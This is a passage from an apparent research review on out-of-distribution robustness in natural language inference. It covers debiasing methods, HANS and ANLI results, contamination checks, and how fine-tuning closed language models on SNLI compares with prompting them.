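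*WANLI* (Liu et al., 2022) starts from MultiNLI pairs that are ambiguous for a trained model. GPT-3 generates new pairs with similar patterns, a filter selects among them, and people revise and label the selected pairs. Training on WANLI gave better results on HANS, ANLI and several other OOD tests than training on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large. Selecting difficult patterns before generation probably helps avoid repetitive examples, but the comparison doesn't separate this effect from those of filtering and human revision.

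### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

Pretraining can improve robustness without any change to the task's training data. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) compared pretrained models with older recurrent, convolutional and bag-of-words models on seven datasets with realistic distribution shifts. The pretrained models lost much less accuracy. More varied pretraining data helped, but larger models weren't always more robust.

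That same year, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models are more robust to spurious correlations because they generalize from the few counterexamples in the training data. When counterexamples were too scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Training on related tasks at the same time helped the models learn more from the few counterexamples they had.

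This helps explain why later encoders do better on HANS after training on the same MultiNLI data. An encoder that already represents subjects and objects well may need only a few of the 261 exceptions to learn that their order matters. A recurrent model must also learn sentence structure from the entailment data. Giving the exceptions extra weight can't make up for a poor representation of that structure, which would fit the small gains that Clark and colleagues got for a recurrent model on HANS, from 50.6% to at most 53.7%.

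Encoders with almost the same in-distribution scores can differ widely out of distribution (OOD). In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained three encoders on all of SNLI. They chose settings without using OOD data and averaged each result over five seeds.

| Encoder | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | SciTail | WANLI | ANLI round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
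| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 85.8 | 71.1 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| DeBERTa-base | 92.6 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 87.8 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 53.2 |

DeBERTa-large scores half a point higher than RoBERTa-large on SNLI and 10 points higher on the first round of ANLI. DeBERTa-base is smaller than RoBERTa-large but performs about as well overall, so size alone doesn't determine robustness. These encoders differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so the differences in the table may not be due entirely to pretraining.

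### Methods designed for the test

A serious objection to the debiasing results is that the researchers knew what the test would contain. Two of the five features in Clark and colleagues' cue model match rules that HANS was built to test: whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. A higher HANS score is useful evidence that the method can suppress a cue that researchers specify in advance, but HANS is no longer an independent test of generalization.

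The reading comprehension results raise the same problem. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences never contain pronouns or numbers from the question, so Clark and colleagues also tried a cue model that ignores such words. With the penalized learned-mixin, this raised the AddSent score from 48.3% to 51.8%. They also used the test sets to choose the penalty's strength, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. The chosen values range from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments, so the choice matters. The plain product has no such setting, so its gains are safer evidence.

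Debiasing without specifying the cue in advance partly answers the objection. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues chose every setting using only training data, then tested the same MultiNLI-trained models on four other entailment datasets. The table shows ordinary BERT's accuracy and how much it changes with confidence regularization. The GLUE diagnostic set contains examples of many linguistic phenomena.

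| Test | Ordinary BERT | Cue chosen for HANS | No cue named |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.5 | +7.6 | +6.2 |
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE, rounds 1 to 3 | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 |

Confidence regularization gains 7.6 points on HANS but an average of only 0.4 on four other datasets, so it helps much less elsewhere than the HANS result suggests. When the method is not given a named cue to correct for, the average gain on those four datasets is about 1.1 points, and most of that comes from SICK, whose labels follow no single rule. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also report better transfer in a test on 12 entailment datasets.

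Newer methods have the same problem when they are evaluated on the same tests. *DBR* (2025) presents a method that, during training, partly masks words that serve as shortcuts. It beats older debiasing methods on HANS and MultiNLI's Hard items without a significant loss on ordinary MultiNLI. But both tests target cues that researchers had known about for years, and earlier methods were compared on them too. OOD tests often rank models differently, so the comparison needs datasets that were not used to design or tune the method. Stacey and colleagues use eleven such datasets, but they study how to choose training data for commercial language models, not how to debias encoders.

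## Larger and prompted language models on shifted tests

Most of the debiasing work started from BERT, but by 2023 researchers could fine-tune models about a hundred times its size. Gupta and colleagues checked which of the field's shifted tests these models still failed. They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 of the pairs of training and test sets used in them. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on each of the 13 training sets.

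In 14 of the 101 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD test. Models trained on MultiNLI, for example, did well on SNLI but not on entailment examples built from dialogues. No reading comprehension model had both an F1 above 90% in-distribution and a similar score out of distribution.

For some of the tests, the table shows the best score among models that reached at least 85% in-distribution. A negative gap means the model did better on the shifted test.

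| Test | Best score | Gap to the same model's in-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word test (Glockner and colleagues) | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| HANS, overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Stress tests (Naik and colleagues) | 76.8 to 90.6 | 0.9 to 14.4 |
| ANLI round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |
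| NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| Quoref | 64.1 | 27.7 |

These 2023 figures are optimistic because each row shows the best of many models, chosen after the fact. Even so, models had improved greatly on the stress tests since 2018, when no model that Naik and colleagues tested scored above 69% on any of them. Scores on HANS improved unevenly, and 70% on the subsequence part is still poor, since guessing gives 50%. Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, because the three parts are equally large and their best scores average only 80.1%.

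The best model on NewsQA scored within three points of the human F1 of 69.4%, so the gap there is weaker evidence of model failure than it seems. The clearest failure was on ANLI round 3, where the score was 49.6%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Better training data helped with some of the remaining problems. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on WANLI, the dataset that GPT-3 and human workers wrote together, scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test and not much lower on any part of HANS or on SNLI's Hard items. Size alone helped less reliably. On CheckList, a collection of small tests that each cover one basic skill, larger models were generally better at spotting duplicate questions, but the gains levelled off, and accuracy on several individual tests fell by 10 points from one size to the next.

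### Contrast sets and automatic attacks

To see whether newer models still fail on contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. Each prompt contained an instruction and eight worked examples. On every dataset, Flan-T5's consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it got every item right, was well below its score on the original items. On ROPES, Quoref and MC-TACO, its consistency was much higher than that of the models Gardner and colleagues had tested in 2020. On BoolQ and DROP, its better scores on the original items didn't bring a matching gain in consistency.

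Flan-T5's fine-tuning data included the training sets of all but one of these datasets, so most of the comparison isn't zero-shot. Flan-T5 shared this advantage with the 2020 models and had many more parameters, but it still gave inconsistent answers to items that differ by a few words. Asking it to write out its reasoning didn't improve consistency on any of the datasets.

Automated attacks edit a sentence until the model's predicted label changes. The usual success rate counts every such change, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. If the edit also changes the correct label, the new prediction isn't necessarily an error. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a sample of edited MultiNLI items and found that three of the five attacks changed the correct label about 40% of the time. They also added a detector for edited text. One attack, TextFooler, succeeded against GPT-2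 XL on 94.9% of items by the usual measure, but on only 6% when the correct label had to stay the same and the edit had to evade the detector. The detector had trained on TextFooler's edits, which partly explains the low figure. GPT-4's labels were also wrong an estimated 10% to 20% of the time.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompted model has no training set for the task, so its zero-shot score depends on how well it interprets the instruction. Early scores were low. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% on HANS zero-shot, about the same as guessing. It scored 60.0% with one example in the prompt and 73.2% with several. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% in all three settings.

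The same pattern appears in *Lost in Inference*, for which Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested three Llama 3.1 models and three Mistral models in 2024. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Zero-shot accuracy was poor on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. Adding one example to the prompt improved accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples.

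These examples came from the same dataset as the test items. They show the model both the label names and which kinds of pairs count as neutral, so a few-shot score isn't strictly an out-of-distribution result. Because one example raised scores so much, the zero-shot scores are weak evidence that a model can't make the inferences.

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, prompted six smaller open models on samples with the same number of items for each label. The table shows the models' baseline accuracy. Random guessing would give 33% on SNLI and SICK and 50% on the other two datasets.

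| Model | SNLI | SICK | SciTail | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 73.6 | 85.5 | 79.1 | 88.1 |
| Phi-3 medium | 87.4 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 87.5 |
| Phi-3 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.3 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 73.2 |

All six models score higher on SICK than the 56.9% reached by the BERT model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on SNLI. The two experiments sampled SICK differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of up to 29 points. A model that never trained on SNLI's labels is less likely to have learned to treat two sentences as descriptions of the same event.

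Phi-3 medium ranks first on SNLI by 11 points but fifth of six on SICK. Training on a lot of SNLI data would produce this pattern, but so would applying a definition of "contradiction" that happened to match SNLI's.

To improve these scores, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez used ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, to look up relations between words in the premise and hypothesis. They sorted the relations into groups, such as "more general or equivalent" and "opposite or different", and prompted the model four times, with a different group each time. A decision tree then combined the four answers. Llama 3.1 gained 11.6 points on both SNLI and SciTail, while Phi-3 medium did not improve significantly on SNLI. The decision tree was trained on labeled items from each dataset, so it could also learn to correct for that dataset's labeling rule. A simple majority vote over the same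 four answers did about as well as the baseline or worse, which suggests that training on labeled items was important to the gain.

### Fine-tuning a language model on SNLI

Companies that sell access to closed models often let customers fine-tune them. Stacey and colleagues examined how this fine-tuning affects performance on other datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R on 10,000 SNLI pairs, less than 2% of the dataset. They then tested the models on SNLI and eleven OOD sets, six in a harder group and five in an easier one.

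The table compares two of the models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, each prompt contained three examples with written-out reasoning. COPA-NLI requires choosing the more likely of two causes or effects. INLI includes implied entailments, which are scored separately here from the rest of the dataset.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Gemini, prompted | Gemini, fine-tuned |
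|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution after fine-tuning) | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| ANLI round 1 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| **Average of the harder group** | 64.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |
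| MultiNLI matched | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 85.1 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| FEVER | 73.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| INLI, other items | 87.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| **Average of the easier group** | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by 7 to 10 points on SNLI and lowered them by 5 to 11 points on the harder group. Scores also rose on MultiNLI, whose instructions and labels are nearly the same as SNLI's. This suggests that part of what the models learned was SNLI's labelling rule.

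The implied entailments fit this explanation for Gemini. In one of them, whispers follow Mrs. Lopez down the street as she tosses an empty chip bag onto her overgrown lawn. The INLI label is entailment for the hypothesis that her neighbors dislike how she neglects her property. An SNLI worker would probably have entered that hypothesis as a caption that might be true. Gemini's accuracy on the implied entailments fell by 26 points, and together with COPA-NLI they account for nearly two thirds of its loss on the harder group. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on them didn't fall, but it was already low before fine-tuning.

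SciTail, which has no contradictions, gives similar evidence for GPT-4o-mini. The model's accuracy was 84.6% with prompting, 76.5% after fine-tuning on 5,000 SNLI pairs, 72.6% after 10,000 and 69.7% after 20,000. When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned it on MultiNLI instead, it scored 85.6%, so the drop on SciTail came from SNLI and not from fine-tuning in general. On the harder group, however, 5,000 SNLI pairs lowered accuracy as much as 20,000 did.

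The prompted models wrote out their reasoning, while the fine-tuned ones answered with a label straight away, so some of the loss on ANLI and COPA-NLI may come from skipping the reasoning. Stacey and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model to write out its reasoning on SNLI, which would help to separate this effect from that of fine-tuning itself. They also used each provider's default settings, which meant two passes through the data for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Gemini, and this could be one reason Gemini lost more.

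### Are the harder tests fair to encoders?

Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. DeBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, scores 93.1% on SNLI, slightly more than any of the three language models. On the harder group it averages 48.4%, compared with 59.5% for Command R, 59.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 65.9% for Gemini. On the easier group, GPT-4o-mini scores only 0.1 points higher than DeBERTa-large, so the evidence for the conclusion comes mostly from the harder group.

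A dataset went into the harder group if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. If anything, this puts GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage against encoders, because it selects tests on which GPT-4o-mini happened to do badly. But it can exaggerate how much GPT-4o-mini lost through fine-tuning, because a score is more likely to be below 70% if fine-tuning lowered it. ANLI round 1, for example, would have been in the easier group if the grouping had used the prompted model's score of 77.0%.

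Averaging over all eleven datasets avoids the problem. On that average, fine-tuning lowers GPT-4o-mini's score from 73.1% to 68.7% and Gemini's from 77.9% to 72.9%. Both models still lose between 4 and 5 points, but Gemini's 11-point drop depends on how the tests are grouped.

ANLI is a more serious problem for the comparison with encoders because it makes up half of the harder group, and its writers looked for sentences that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong. DeBERTa is closely related to these models, so this selection may put it at a disadvantage against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, which were not used to choose the sentences.

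| Model, fine-tuned on SNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds | Other three harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 43.9 | 52.9 |
| Command R | 57.4 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 65.7 |

GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa-large by 16 points on ANLI and by 6.5 on the other tests. Without ANLI, the language models' advantage is smaller and comes from COPA-NLI and the implied entailments. On WANLI, DeBERTa-large scores 61.6%, within about a point of all three language models.

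These results don't isolate the effect of architecture because, as Stacey and colleagues point out, recent language models are also larger and have had much more pretraining. The cause of the better scores may not matter to someone choosing a baseline. If a method raises BERT's score on HANS, that is little evidence that it would help models that start from a much better score.

### Choosing or generating better training pairs

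Debiasing methods that change the loss can't be used on a closed model, because the customer can only choose the training examples. Stacey and colleagues therefore kept the training set at 10,000 pairs and replaced up to 1,500 of them, the same number for each label. They tried several ways of choosing the new pairs.

In one method, the fine-tuned model labels another 10,000 SNLI pairs, and the pairs with the highest entropy go into a new training set. If pₖ is the model's probability for label k, the entropy is

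H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11, and an uncertain one of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has an entropy of 1.09. Other methods pick pairs that the model labels wrongly, or pairs that it rates as most difficult on a scale from 1 to 10. Another method joins three hypotheses that workers wrote for the same premise. The joined hypothesis is a contradiction if any of the three is, neutral if none is a contradiction but at least one is neutral, and an entailment if all three are.

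They also had the model generate new pairs before fine-tuning, on 51 subjects ranging from railways to propaganda leaflets. The simplest version had one-sentence premises. A more complex version had four-sentence premises, with hypotheses that depended on more than one of those sentences. The model labeled each pair eight times, and they kept only the pairs that got the same label every time.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers judged 50 pairs per method, and the last column shows how often that judgement differed from the label.

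| Pairs added | Harder group | Easier group | Doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 79.6 | 4% |
| Wrongly labeled by the model | 59.4 | 78.6 | 54% |
| Highest entropy | 61.1 | 80.3 | 24% |
| Rated most difficult | 60.5 | 79.9 | 16% |
| Three hypotheses joined | 60.8 | 78.9 | – |
| Generated, short and simple | 58.8 | 83.3 | 4% |
| Generated, long and complex | 60.9 | 82.2 | 12% |
| No fine-tuning at all | 64.8 | 83.0 | – |

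Many of the pairs the model got wrong had doubtful labels, which explains why training on them didn't help. Debiasing methods that give extra weight to counterexamples have the same weakness.

The entropy method has the best score on the harder group, but COPA-NLI alone accounts for 1.25 points of its 1.45-point gain. Results on COPA-NLI vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for this method. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 seeds, the gain shrank to 0.9 points. The smaller gain is statistically significant, but about four fifths of it still comes from COPA-NLI.

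Generated pairs help the easier group much more. About half of the 3.7-point gain from short pairs comes from SciTail, where training on SNLI had hurt performance the most. Since the model wrote and labeled these pairs before it was fine-tuned, training on them may mainly preserve how it originally labeled pairs. Generating pairs about the same subjects as a test set didn't raise the score on that test any further, which fits this explanation.

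No method brought GPT-4o-mini back to the 64.8% it scored on the harder group without fine-tuning. Gemini recovered to 68.7% with long and complex pairs, still below the 76.9% it scored before fine-tuning. For Command R, both kinds of generated data lowered the score on the harder group. These methods can limit the side effects for someone who needs high accuracy on SNLI-like text, but the prompted model was still the better choice on hard and unfamiliar items.

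### Other comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023). They objected that earlier studies had compared large prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. When they gave the same model 16 examples, either as training data or in the prompt, fine-tuning generalized out of distribution about as well as prompting, and better for larger models. More training examples improved its generalization further.

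Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), found that fine-tuning was less robust than in-context learning on reversals and similar rules. In a reversal, a model learns that A is B and then must answer a question about B. Stacey and colleagues note that this work tests specific rules, while their own study covers a range of entailment datasets.

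The three results need not conflict. Sixteen examples can teach a model the format and the labels without teaching it much about how captions differ from other text, while 10,000 pairs from one source contain many patterns specific to that source. Fine-tuning also can't lower the score much for a model that does poorly from a prompt, but Gemini was already scoring 92.3% on COPA-NLI. Testing this explanation would require varying the number of examples from 16 to 10,000 on one strong model and one weak one, with the same tests throughout.

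### Unknown training data

It's often hard to tell whether a test is out-of-distribution for a prompted model, because such a model is trained on a large part of the public web and its developers usually don't publish a list of the texts. SNLI and its labels, for example, have been online since 2015, so they may be in the training data.

Two kinds of overlap between pretraining text and a test's dataset can make the test easier than it looks. The pretraining text may include the test items with their labels, so that a model can recall the answers. Or it may include only the training part of the dataset. The model then can't have memorized any test item, but it can have learned the habits of the dataset's writers, and the test is in-distribution just as it is for a fine-tuned encoder. Flan-T5 is a documented case of the second kind. For most closed models, nobody outside the company can tell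 whether either kind of overlap occurred.

The most direct check of the first kind is in *Lost in Inference*. Madaan and colleagues trained two models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens of text that they could search. They scored each test item by how much of it occurs in the training text in runs of at least eight tokens, and called items above some threshold contaminated. The estimated gain from contamination is then

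gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on uncontaminated items

The gain was close to zero on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS, although large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI counted as contaminated at low thresholds. Both datasets take their premises from public text, so a match often shows that the model was trained on the premise but not that it was trained on the label. Almost every ANLI item matched at the lowest threshold, leaving too few clean items for a reliable comparison.

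Madaan and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain high scores on these tests, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Their 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so it had no high scores to explain. The 70-billion-parameter model is better evidence, but only for one known collection of training text. Other developers may have used different text or deliberately added entailment data in later training.

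### Judging whether a statement is familiar

Even without any overlap, pretraining can give a model a shortcut. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) describes two such shortcuts. One is "attestation bias", in which a model relies on whether it has memorized the hypothesis as true rather than on whether the premise supports it. Suppose the premise is "Ann flew to Paris" and the hypothesis is "Paris is the capital of France". The correct answer is "neutral", because the hypothesis is true but the premise doesn't support it. A model with attestation bias answers "entailment" because the hypothesis is familiar.

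McKenna and colleagues take the idea from the hypothesis-only classifiers of Poliak and colleagues, but they do no training. They ask the model about the hypothesis and compare the answer with the model's entailment judgement. They suspect that a similar effect contributed to some of the earlier hypothesis-only scores.

Their other shortcut, "relative frequency bias", relies on word frequency. General words like "run" tend to be more common than the specific words that entail them, like "sprint", so a model can often get the direction of an entailment right by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common word. The rule fails when the more common word is unrelated, as in "She sprinted" and "She ate".

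McKenna and colleagues report large effects of both shortcuts in three families of language models. A later paper, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), proposes a formal account of why frequency can outweigh the prompt. In simplified form, let c(k, t) be how often a name k occurs together with a fact t in the pretraining text. The text then gives the model a prior expectation of

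π(t | k) = c(k, t) / Σⱼ c(k, tⱼ)

If "Paris" occurs 900 times with France and 100 times with Texas (invented numbers), the prior for France is 0.9. If the premise is about a man from Paris, Texas, the model must override this prior in order to reject the hypothesis that he comes from France.

A newly written test avoids contamination because its items can't appear in earlier text, but a model can still use what it has read about Paris to judge a new sentence about the city. Replacing real names with invented ones would reduce this reliance on prior knowledge. The replacement usually leaves the correct label unchanged, so a model that changes its answer was relying on something other than the premise.

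### What entailment tests still measure

Developers of large language models had largely stopped reporting entailment scores by 2024. Madaan and colleagues found in *Lost in Inference* that the tests still separate strong models from weak ones. Larger models in each family did better on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI, and their own 70-billion-parameter model improved fairly steadily during training. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI round 3, which left the most room for improvement.

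Many of the remaining errors on MultiNLI seem to come from the labels. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the errors made by Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, and found some ambiguity in all of them. One premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered "neutral". When 100 people labeled this pair for a dataset called ChaosNLI, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral.

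ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of about 1,500 pairs from SNLI and 1,500 from MultiNLI. The majority label differs from the original on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Scoring against the majority label instead of the original raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on the MultiNLI pairs from 64.0% to 69.7%. These pairs are harder than average, so the figures don't represent the full datasets. But they suggest that on some items, higher accuracy would only mean agreeing with one group of annotators over another.

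A model can instead try to match how people's answers are spread. Madaan and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of human labels, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two,

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log₂(P / M), summed over the labels. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. On the Cuba pair, a model that put all its probability on "neutral" would get 0.48, and one that split it evenly between "neutral" and "contradiction" would get 0.03. Larger models came closer to the human distributions, but all of them remained much further away than one group of people is from another. This measure therefore still has room for improvement where accuracy has little.

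### Dated scores

The next table lists the ANLI round 3 results in order of publication. The Llama score is for the development set and the others are for the test set.

| Model | Year | How it learned the task | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 44.4 |
| Best of 19 models | 2023 | Fine-tuned on an older entailment dataset | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | A few examples in the prompt | At most 70 |
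| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | Three examples with reasoning | 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Three examples with reasoning | 67.1 |

With three examples in its prompt, Gemini beat RoBERTa by almost 23 points, even though RoBERTa had been trained on ANLI. Gemini has part of that lead because ANLI's writers tried to fool RoBERTa, but the best models in the table also score far above chance on a test that once seemed too hard for them.

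The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that both fine-tuned and prompted models are still far from human performance on entailment in unfamiliar domains. Its evidence on prompted models is a test of Llama-2 and Mistral, both from 2023, in which the best F1 was 51.77%, from Llama-2 with three examples. The prompted models in the table are considerably stronger.

A search found no ANLI or HANS scores for models released in 2026. The DROP results published by Wu and colleagues in 2025 cover only open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The newest models with results on a related test are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guo and colleagues asked them to summarize opinions across 50 comments, which is quite different from judging whether one sentence follows from another.
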